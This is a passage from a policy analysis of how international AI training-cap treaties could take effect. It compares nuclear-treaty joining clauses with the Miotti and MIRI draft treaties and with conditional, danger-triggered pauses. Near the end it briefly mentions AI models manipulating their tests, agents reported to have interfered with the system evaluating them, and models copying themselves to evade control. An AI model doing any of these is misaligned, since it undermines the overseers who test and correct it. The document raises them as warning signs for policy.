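Under the original shares, if American companies own 6 of the 10 percentage points located outside the United States and China, counting by owner gives the United States 81 percent, China 15 percent and everyone else 4 percent. American ratification alone would then meet any threshold up to 81 percent instead of 75. China could still block any threshold above 85 percent, because its share hasn't changed.

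If Chinese companies owned 3 of the 10 points instead, China would have 18 percent and could block any threshold above 82 percent. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent, so China could block only thresholds above about 95 percent, and a cap with an 86 percent threshold could take effect without it. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

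Ownership can be misleading too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. A Chinese developer can often legally rent computing capacity abroad, and that capacity would count for China only if the treaty assigned capacity to its user. Counting by user would track AI activity more closely, but officials would need to see private cloud contracts to do it.

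The depositary of a share-based AI treaty would therefore have to estimate each state's share as well as count ratifications. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese data as a lower bound, and an error of a few percentage points could determine whether the cap had taken effect. A government might also reveal chips if it wanted a veto, or conceal them if it didn't.

Drafters could instead base the trigger on each country's share of the computing that has gone into frontier models, rather than on the chips it holds. Using Epoch's database of notable models, Poleg found in August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of this computing, so nearly any threshold above the larger of their two shares would require both to join. This measure is closer to what a training cap forbids, but it depends on estimates for models whose developers may disclose little. A drafter who wants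 a cap to wait for both powers can avoid all these calculations by naming the two countries in the treaty.

### A plain number

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only fifty ratifications, from any states, to take effect. *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that under Article 15 the treaty would enter into force ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify in October 2020. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, about three and a half years after its adoption, even though every nuclear-armed state had boycotted the negotiations.

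The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons required 50 ratifications, which could come from any states. No single country could block it by staying out, but it could also take effect without any nuclear-armed members, and it did. An AI cap with this clause could bind Canada and 49 countries that have no frontier developers while leaving American and Chinese companies free to exceed it. Raising the number wouldn't solve the problem, because the United Nations has 193 members and even a requirement of 190 ratifications could be met without the United States and China.

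A trigger that only requires a certain number of states to join can bring the limit into force before rivals have joined. A state that joins therefore has to be willing to restrain itself without them. Some governments might accept this, particularly if they have no large training runs to give up.

### Full conditions that a state can waive

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, has a very demanding trigger, but individual states can get around it. Article 28 of the original text (now Article 29) required all the region's eligible states to ratify, outside powers with territory in the region to accept the ban there, and the nuclear powers to promise to respect it. The members also had to conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

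The second paragraph of the article lets each state waive these requirements for itself, wholly or in part. The treaty then binds that state when it deposits its declaration, or once any requirements it kept have been met. The United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1969) records that Costa Rica waived the requirements when it ratified in August 1969. By January 1989, the treaty was in force for 23 states, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*.

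Brazil used the clause the other way, ratifying in 1968 without a waiver. Argentina, its main rival, signed but did not ratify, so the treaty did not bind Brazil, whose armed forces later pursued a secret nuclear programme. In 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and in 1994 Argentina ratified and both waived the remaining conditions. For 26 years Brazil had the kind of promise that an AI joining trigger would offer, but that promise brought little restraint until the two rivals could check on each other.

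Meeting the full conditions still mattered because it enlarged the treaty's zone. According to NTI's *Treaty of Tlatelolco*, Article 4 at first limits the zone to the territory of states for which the treaty is in force, then extends it across a much larger part of the western hemisphere once everyone has met the requirements. Cuba, the last state in the region to ratify, did so in 2002.

An AI treaty could likewise take effect only once the United States, China and every other state with large AI data centres had joined and a working inspectorate was in place. Canada could waive all these conditions and accept the cap at once. It could also waive only the requirement that the smaller states join, and still wait for the United States and China.

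A transitional article of the Tlatelolco treaty, quoted by Law Insider, lets a state cancel its waiver through the same procedure as for leaving the treaty, except that the cancellation takes effect on the day the state delivers notice. If Canada waived too early under an AI treaty, a similar rule would let it keep its ratification and go back to waiting for rivals to join.

### What signatories owe while they wait

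The test ban is the longest trial of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force. A nuclear test by a signatory would arguably breach that duty. According to the Korea Times, there have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed, carried out all the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature.

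IPPNW goes further and describes all signatories as compliant. That is disputed, since President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. The treaty also isn't the only restraint on testing, because the major nuclear powers have voluntary moratoria, some older than the treaty. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Russia has promised not to test as long as the United States doesn't. That restraint could end quickly, and in October 2025 Trump announced that he intended to resume testing.

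While waiting for the treaty to take effect, signatories have built most of what they need to check compliance. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organisation, described the work in Chernenko's Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. The monitoring system will have 337 facilities that detect signs of an explosion, such as seismic waves and radioactive particles, and more than 90 percent of it is ready. Russia finished its 32 facilities in December 2023, after revoking its ratification. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, but about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing one in Namibia at the time of the interview.

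While they waited for the treaty to take effect, signatories to an AI cap could also practise inspections and agree on how to count chips. They would probably gain less from the wait than signatories to a nuclear test ban, because a training run doesn't produce seismic waves that other countries can record. Satellites may reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. If inspections couldn't begin until the trigger was met, signatories would lack much of the evidence they needed to judge whether a rival was already holding back. They could get some of that evidence by applying the reporting rules provisionally.

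### Protection, vetoes and delay

The table gives each formula as a drafter might write it for an AI cap. The waiting periods are those of the original treaties.

| AI version | Protects a state from stopping alone? | Who can hold it up? | Wait in the earlier treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Yes, against either power | Either power | Test ban: 30 years so far |
| Both powers plus twenty others | Yes, against either power | Either power, or many smaller states together | Non-proliferation: 20 months |
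| More than 85% of compute | Yes, while the shares stay near 75/15/10 | Either power, on the same shares | Kyoto: about 7 years |
| Any fifty states | No | No single state | Nuclear prohibition: about 3.5 years |
| Full conditions with waivers | Yes, until a state waives them | Any required state, but only for those that keep the conditions | Tlatelolco: 2.5 years for Costa Rica, 35 for the whole region |

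The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect quickly because the governments it named supported it, while the United States has held back the test ban through several changes of president. The difference in waits therefore doesn't show that one formula is faster than another. If Washington and Beijing both wanted an AI cap, a two-state trigger could be met within months. If either did not, no wording would make the cap both protective and quick.

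A cap that takes effect only once China joins gives China a veto, but drafters can avoid creating unnecessary vetoes. For a training cap, the best starting point is probably a trigger that names the two powers and requires a modest number of other states to join. Waivers would let a willing government go first without forcing the others to follow.

They might also want a way out of a long deadlock, such as letting the states that had ratified vote after five years to begin without a holdout. But a government that had ratified only because the cap would wait for China could then be outvoted and bound while China raced. To keep its protection, it would need the right to stay out of the early start. Each state would then decide for itself, much as under the Tlatelolco waiver.

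## The published AI treaty drafts and their joining clauses

Three draft treaties to limit AI training worldwide, one from 2023 and two from 2025, have the structure of a finished treaty, from preamble to withdrawal clause. None requires both the United States and China to join before the limit takes effect. The 2023 draft would take effect once any two countries had ratified it. The 2025 drafts set deadlines counted from their entry into force, but neither contains a rule for determining that date.

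Both 2025 drafts reserve seats for the great powers on a governing council, and one puts the United States and China in charge of almost everything. A reserved seat for a rival doesn't protect a state that wants to stop only if the rival stops. That state needs a clause that delays its own duties until the rival joins.

### A cap that any two states could start

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil. Its members would meet every year in Geneva. The draft takes some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 2023 blueprint called the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

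Members would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower Danger Threshold starts at 10²¹ FLOP. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing they need.

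The ban covers possession and use, so it applies to existing models. *Summary*, a 2026 digest of the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A country that joined Miotti's treaty in 2023 would have had to shut down GPT-4 and forbid its successors.

Under Article XIII, the treaty enters into force "60 days after the date of the deposit of the second instrument of ratification", so any two states can bring it into force. If Canada and New Zealand both ratified in January, the cap would bind them by March, and Canadians could no longer use any American chatbot trained above the threshold. American and Chinese companies could carry on as before. The cap would bind each later member about a month after it joined.

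A requirement of two ratifications is technically a joining trigger, since one country can't start the treaty alone, but it gives a cautious state almost no protection. The nuclear prohibition treaty could take effect without any nuclear-armed state because it needed only fifty ratifications from any countries, and a treaty that needs only two could start without the main rivals even more easily. If the article had named the United States and China as the two required states, neither would have had to stop while the other raced.

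A low membership threshold would help with preparations, which two willing governments could begin without waiting for others. Members would have to report their large stocks of chips, practise halting a training run, set up a hotline between leaders and negotiate an international agency to check compliance. But under Article XIII, the ban starts on the same day as these preparations.

Its ban would also take effect before anyone could verify compliance. Members would declare their own hardware and promise only to negotiate access for independent investigators. If the United States and China both ratified, each would have to stop while the inspectorate was still under discussion. Once the agency existed, it could adjust both thresholds, and it could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

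States that stayed out would lose very little. The draft contains no trade ban or sanctions. Members would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response. Article VII would spread the benefits of safe AI "globally", which includes countries that never joined. A country could stay out, keep training AI, and still receive those benefits. This is the outcome worth 4 to the country outside and 0 to the country inside in the earlier worked example.

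### The draft on the book's website

MIRI's first draft appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has fifteen articles. Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer examples of useful provisions rather than a text ready to sign. They expect governments to divide the contents among several treaties.

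The website draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as Miotti's does, but it doesn't ban the use of larger models that already exist. Instead it adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product or gives it new skills. Any new training of a model made before the treaty counts as post-training. Members would report each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency didn't answer within 30 days, the run would count as approved, though the agency could give notice that it needed longer.

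Every member would have one vote in a general conference. An Executive Council of fifteen would do most of the governing, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten for states that the conference elects. The council would decide most questions by majority, and no member would have a veto. If eight of the fifteen voted to lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP, the lower cap would bind the United States and China even if both had voted against it.

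The draft mentions its entry into force four times: in the definition of post-training, in two 120-day deadlines (for gathering chips and for registering them), and in the clause on a review conference three years later. The draft has no article on signature, ratification or accession, so it never specifies what must happen before the 120 days begin.

The five reserved seats show which states the drafters expected to join, but they don't require those states to join before the treaty takes effect. A council meeting needs two-thirds of the members. The ten elected states make up exactly two-thirds of the fifteen, so on paper they could run the agency with all five great-power seats empty. The drafters surely didn't intend this. They left the details of the seats to an annex, and negotiators would probably notice the gap early. Still, nothing in the current text postpones the cap until the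 United States and China join.

### The November 2025 draft

The agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's governance team published in November 2025, keeps the website draft's numbers and much of its wording but changes who is in charge.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set the ban at a compute level they think is safe with 2025 algorithms, with some room for improvement. By the middle of that year, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly, so no treaty could recall them. People could keep using those models, but the 10²³ limit would stop anyone from upgrading them on a large scale.

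#### Chips and research

Most of the checks concern hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities it had declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would not have that many at home. Companies could still own their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Factories whose output the coalition couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

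The figure of 16 H100s comes from calculating that, used efficiently, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 160 could reach that amount in about ten weeks. The drafters think inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. One secret run slightly above the cap wouldn't produce superintelligence, because the cap is well below the level they consider dangerous, but small sites will be the hard part of verifying that a rival has stopped.

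Compute limits alone would not hold back better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, by one estimate the drafters cite. Article VIII therefore restricts research. A technical body would class sensitive work as either "Controlled", which members must monitor, or "Banned". The website draft had restricted any research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The November text covers only work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or weaken the checks, and it leaves out applications such as medical diagnosis and robots built for a particular task.

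Each member would need a national agency to enforce these rules, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers abroad. The drafters consider this feasible because the number of relevant people is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with a critical group that probably numbers in the hundreds.

#### Two governments in charge

Under Article III, the Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. Its members would act by consensus, appoint the head of the technical body and pay the regular budget, and they could veto the technical body's decisions. The website draft divided the budget among all treaty members, so the November version would be cheaper for a small country to join.

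Canada would also have less say. Any training run above 10²² FLOP in any member country would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A Toronto company training a medical model at 10²³ FLOP would need both approvals unless the technical body had made an exception for that kind of work. The council could also amend the agreement by itself, so Canada would in effect be accepting whatever the United States and China later agreed. Other members could suggest amendments but couldn't block them, whereas under the website draft any single member could stop an amendment by rejecting it.

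The arrangement seems designed to make signing tolerable for the United States and China, the two states that matter most, since neither could be outvoted. It also weakens enforcement against them. A challenge inspection, which sends inspectors to a suspected site at short notice, requires consensus on the council, so either country could refuse one on its own territory. The council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the rules. The website draft lets a majority order a challenge inspection over a member's objection.

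Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using satellites and intelligence services. The technical body would pass both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide sites from them, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. That might well be enough to expose a giant secret data centre. The chance of detecting smaller sites is harder to judge, and in the earlier worked example the temptation to cheat disappeared only once the chance of detection was above one in three.

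### The clause that is missing

The November draft, like the website version, refers to entry into force without defining it. Article V's 120-day period starts then, and Article XIV calls for a review conference "Three years after the entry into force of this Agreement". None of the fifteen articles sets a number of ratifications, names a state that must ratify, or describes how a country joins.

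The treaty text does not require both the United States and China to join before the cap begins, though the commentary leaves little doubt that the drafters want both in. According to the notes on Article III, a viable deal "would require that both countries are party to any agreement". MIRI describes the draft as an agreement between the two, "to be later joined by other nations". But a depositary who had to decide whether the cap had begun would apply the treaty text.

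The Vienna Convention's default rule would then apply, and the treaty would wait for every state that had helped negotiate it. The result depends on who was in the room:

- If the United States and China negotiated alone, both would have to ratify. The default would work exactly like a trigger that named them.
- If they invited thirty other governments, all thirty-two would have to ratify, and any of them could hold up the cap.
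- If the United States negotiated with its allies and China stayed away, the cap could begin without China.

The third case would bind American companies while Chinese ones raced, and only part of the treaty would work. The ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would apply from the start because it needs nobody's cooperation. But no member could get approval for a medium-sized run, because there would be no Chinese inspector to sign, and the council, which acts by consensus, would be missing one of its two founding members. The draft depends on China's participation but gives no legal protection to a state that signs before China does.

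Taiwan complicates writing the missing clause. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing doesn't recognise it as a state and would object to counting its ratification. Scher and colleagues point to how Taiwan handles the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It isn't a member, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement that includes the United States. The same approach could work for chips. Taiwan's status is another reason to name the two powers in the trigger, because a formula based on shares of chip production would force negotiators to decide which country's share includes Taiwan's factories.

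Drafters could fix the omission in a sentence or two, and it may be deliberate. The numbers are only first guesses, the drafters expect governments to rewrite the text, and diplomats tend to settle ratification clauses late. But the clause matters more here than in most treaties, because a state that accepts a low cap on training gives up a great deal as soon as the treaty takes effect, and the clause would determine whether that could happen before its rival had agreed.

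### Penalties for staying out

Both MIRI drafts treat non-members far more harshly than Miotti's does. Under Article I, only members may "own or operate AI chips" that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. The treaty wouldn't bind non-members, so the rule would work by restricting their suppliers. Under Article VI, members would generally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Sales of other advanced chips would need permission. The drafts define "advanced" as made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes many ordinary processors. Non-members could still rent supervised chips in member countries through the cloud, though Scher and colleagues note that members could end this access if necessary.

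Article XII would let a member take "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that anyone, member or not, was working towards superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. It would have to keep the action proportionate, limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop when the threat had ended. The article rules out regime change and annexation. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review the action.

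A definition in Article II broadens this. Both drafts presume that any AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence unless the treaty's technical body has authorised it. If France stayed out and a French company trained a commercial model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took, members could treat it as a superintelligence project. They would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, which would be very hard if the model were a chatbot. But as a non-member, France would not have agreed to the presumption or to the promise not to regard an attack as aggression.

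The legal basis for acting first is also doubtful. The drafts cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that a threat that develops as fast as superintelligence may require it. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run isn't one in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues reply that states act against such threats whatever treaties say, citing the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They think an explicit warning deters better than an unspoken one and makes it easier to limit abuse. These are reasonable arguments for putting the threat in writing, but they don't make it lawful.

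### MIRI's reply on holdouts

A common objection is that some countries will stay out and build superintelligence anyway, so stopping would only let reckless states overtake cautious ones. In a reply, MIRI accepts much of this. One careless project outside the treaty could undo every member's sacrifice. Researchers might move to countries without restrictions, and companies there could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance. Monitoring outsiders costs the most money at the beginning, when there are many of them and few members to share the work.

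MIRI's answer depends mainly on the chip supply chain. American companies design most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three Korean and American companies dominate the specialized memory. China is trying to build its own version of each step but is making slow progress. MIRI argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

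Members would also encourage countries to join by offering newcomers time on the coalition's computers for useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. The United States and China would join early and pay for most of the initial monitoring. Countries that still refused to join could face import bans on their AI services. A researcher who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest.

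This is fairly convincing for a small country with few chips. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects this to take many years for a state with little computing power. That estimate assumes the research ban works. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as they have in the past, after five years a holdout would need only about 1/240 as many chips as it needs now.

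The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than MIRI suggests. MIRI hopes for membership at least as wide as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's and cites the sanctions on North Korea as a model for dealing with defiant states. North Korea built its weapons anyway, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The world has so far survived four nuclear-armed states outside that treaty, but a system that failed four times would be useless for AI if, as MIRI believes, one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

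The larger gap is that the reply doesn't explain what the United States should do if China refuses to join. It explains how a coalition that already includes both powers could handle other countries. Beyond that, it offers only the general hope that countries with many chips depend on trade with one power or the other and will respond to pressure. China is least exposed to a cut-off because it has its own chip industry, and it is the holdout that a joining trigger is meant to guard against.

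#### Protection or pressure

If the MIRI drafts had a joining trigger, their penalties for outsiders would begin only once the required states had joined, because the penalties are part of the treaty. If China were one of those states, the others could not use the penalties to make it join, since the treaty would not be in force until it did. With China left out of the trigger, the other states could cut off its supply of chips, but the treaty's cap on training would bind them while China went on training.

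One way round this is to put the chip controls and the training cap in separate treaties. Both drafts anticipate that governments would divide the work among several agreements. The countries that control the chip supply could begin tracking and restricting sales under one treaty, while the cap in another would take effect only once the United States and China had both joined. Export controls don't need a treaty, and the United States has used them against China for years. But if the other countries formed a chip cartel and left a place for China, Beijing would have good reason to see it as an ultimatum, and might speed up its own chip production instead of signing.

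A trigger would help with another of MIRI's worries. If monitoring non-members is most expensive when the treaty has few members, small countries have a reason to let others join first. A clause that delayed all the treaty's obligations until the United States, China and perhaps twenty others had joined would spare early signatories that expensive period.

### How the drafts compare

| | Compute cap, 2023 | Website draft, 2025 | November draft, 2025 |
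|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Larger models that already exist | Banned, including their use | Use allowed, but no post-training above 10²³ | Use allowed, but no post-training above 10²³ |
| Training under supervision | 10²¹ to 10²⁴, by national regulators | 10²² to 10²⁴, by a new agency | 10²² to 10²⁴, by American and Chinese inspectors |
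| When it binds | 60 days after any two ratifications | Not stated | Not stated |
| Must the United States and China join first? | No | The text doesn't require it | The commentary expects it, but the text doesn't require it |
| Who governs | An agency that members would negotiate later | A council of fifteen, mostly by majority | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| States outside | No penalties | No AI chips, and force as a last resort | No AI chips, and force as a last resort |

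The drafts agree most closely on the cap on training compute, but by repeating Miotti's 2023 figure in 2025, MIRI's drafters allowed considerably more capable models than he had. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 could do roughly what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ two years earlier. All three drafts include procedures for lowering the cap, but these apply only after the treaty has taken effect, so no member body could tighten it during a long wait for a holdout.

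The drafts differ on which countries should start a halt. Miotti's treaty could begin with any two willing governments and add others later, but nothing would stop the strongest developers from ignoring it. The November draft would begin with the two governments that have the most to give up, and relies on their combined influence to bring in the rest. The website draft spreads power more widely than the November draft and would probably appeal more to smaller states, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting a council that could outvote them on how much AI they may build.

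A government that wants to promise restraint only if its rivals join could not safely ratify any of the three drafts as written. It could instead pass the necessary laws and withhold its ratification document until the United States and China had deposited theirs. This would protect it as well as a trigger in the treaty would, but it could change its mind at any time before depositing, so its rivals would have to trust its word. If Washington and Beijing both withheld their documents this way, each would be waiting for the other to deposit first.

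## Limits that start when AI becomes dangerous or when checks are ready

A treaty can be in force among all the main rivals before its central limit takes effect. Under the best-known "conditional" AI treaty, states would join first, and a pause would begin only when government testers judged a model too dangerous. Under other plans, a limit would begin only once inspectors could tell whether each country had stopped.

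### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME magazine in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues set out its provisions in March 2025, as a list of recommendations rather than a text ready to sign. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and it would work in four steps:

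1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a training-compute threshold and revise it over time. The paper proposes no figure.
2. A developer that goes above the threshold must let public testers examine the model during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers can study the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and risk management.
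3. The institutes decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use.
4. If they decide that it does, the member states must make sure that its development stops.

Only the pause would be delayed until AI became dangerous. The audits would apply from the start, as would a duty on cloud companies to report how much computing their customers use. If a Toronto company were training a very large model, testers would examine the model from the day the treaty bound Canada, but the company could continue training until the testers objected.

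The treaty's limit applies when a model is dangerous, regardless of which states have joined. The paper says the treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective, but none of its provisions delays the limit until they join. If only Canada and France joined, they would have to halt a dangerous Canadian or French model while American and Chinese companies continued. A government that wanted protection against this would have to add a provision that the limit starts only once rival states join.

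The pause in the 2025 paper is also narrow, applying only to the model that the institutes have judged too risky. Under the broader 2024 version, each member would have halted any potentially unsafe training on its territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. If the United States leads China by about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the narrow rule could leave the United States pausing alone even though both countries had joined the treaty. An American developer would have to stop training when its model failed the tests, while a Chinese competitor could continue until its own model failed.

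*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for AI companies. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research, and other developers pause related work once they are notified. They all study the capability and put precautions in place before resuming. A treaty could adopt the same rule, so that one failed test would pause similar projects in every member country.

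### Who decides that a model is dangerous

The most revealing tests need deep access to a model, and the testers may need security clearances. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country, and that institutes would have to accept each other's results. China would then have to trust an American institute's tests of American models. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. The recommendations include no voting rule for when institutes disagree.

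They also leave the standard of proof unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows only if they determine that it does. If the testers are unsure, the model should stop under the first standard but may continue under the second.

Researchers disagree about whether a pause should require proof that AI is dangerous or whether developers should have to prove that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice build a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers show that their systems are safe, as in other high-risk industries. Requiring proof of danger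 would make a pause rarer and easier to defend, while requiring proof of safety would make it start sooner, perhaps immediately, because developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions.

The paper cites the US nuclear regulator's goal for reactors, a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, as an example of a risk level that AI developers might have to meet. But nobody yet knows how to design AI tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, so any such figure for the risk of losing control of an AI would be largely a guess.

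### From "if-then" commitments to a treaty

The Observatory built its treaty on a 2024 policy paper in Science, in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended "if-then commitments". These take effect if testers find red-line capabilities in a frontier system. For example, a company might promise that if its model can copy itself to other computers without help, then it will stop training until it can prevent this.

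Such a promise lets people accept the same rule even if they disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Those who think dangerous AI is decades away expect no limits for a long time, while those who expect it next year get limits that would take effect then.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply similar reasoning to AI that does AI research. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow such work through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work. Fist and colleagues would first specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI reached that point, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models.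 They aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm. Their proposed response is much milder than a halt, which makes it easier to accept but gives a rival less assurance.

### Racing to the edge

The main objection to a danger trigger is that it lets every country race until AI is nearly out of control and then requires all of them to stop in time. A breakthrough between two tests could take a model past the danger threshold. Each government would also have to stop just when its own project looked most valuable and it had the most reason to fear that a rival was about to finish.

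A South China Morning Post article written during the 2025 US-China trade talks argues for a conditional treaty that would restrict AI development only when serious threats get close. Forecasts for human-level AI ranged from two or three years to a decade, and the treaty would allow for this uncertainty. The article says this solves "the timing problem". It solves part of that problem, because governments wouldn't have to give up years of useful AI because of a forecast, but the article doesn't show that they could stop development once the threat was close.

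The treaty's design offers a better defence, because testers would already be inside the companies, cloud providers would already be reporting, and members would already be checking each other's hardware when the order came. The institutes could also set their threshold well below the point of danger. How much this helps depends on the margin, and no one can say how large it should be.

A narrow margin would be risky because, as Scher and colleagues warn, governments must control the use of a dangerous model once it exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run the model. It concludes that containment at that point "may prove prohibitively difficult" and that never training the model would be far easier.

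A formal model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) produces a similar result for a single laboratory. A pause makes the laboratory hold its current AI system for longer, which is more dangerous the more capable that system is, but it also reduces the risk from later steps. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total risk on the paper's scale and removes 0.201, about seven times as much. The two amounts are equal for a pause that starts just under 13 months in, and any later pause raises the total risk.

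The exact month means little outside that example, and the model doesn't include rival states. It also assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If risk rises faster than that, even an early pause could backfire, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory advances more quickly afterward. Still, the reason late pauses do badly applies more generally. A danger trigger stops development when the most dangerous AI model so far already exists, so a treaty that uses one also needs rules for securing that model or shutting it down.

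In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, without waiting for a test result. The pause is meant to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. If talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

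### Warning signs instead of a red line

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would keep the condition but have it apply earlier. She is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. Like the critics, she thinks it may be too late to act once a model can copy itself or evade control. She wants the United States and China to agree in advance on signs that such abilities are approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Specified development steps would slow or stop when those signs appeared.

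Her possible indicators include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- a sharp advance towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- an unusual jump in the use of computing power
- ways of building AI that leave humans less able to see what it is doing

Wagman thinks the United States and China could agree on preventing catastrophe, because neither gains from losing control of its own AI systems, though she doesn't expect them to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. Since perfect verification is impossible, she argues that the pact should make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying becomes the rational choice.

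Early signs are easier to find than a proven catastrophe, but they are more ambiguous. Computing use can jump because a company has trained a dangerous model or because it has gained customers. Some signs may already have appeared. Wagman cites the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, in which the agents tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. If the pact counted that as a warning sign, its limits might start the day it took effect, and a government that had signed because it expected years without limits would feel cheated. Negotiators would need to record the state of each indicator on the day of signing and specify how much change would count as a warning.

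### Waiting for the inspectors

A readiness trigger addresses the fear of undetected cheating by making the limit take effect only when inspectors have a good enough chance of catching a violation. In the earlier worked example, such cheating left an honest signatory with 0.

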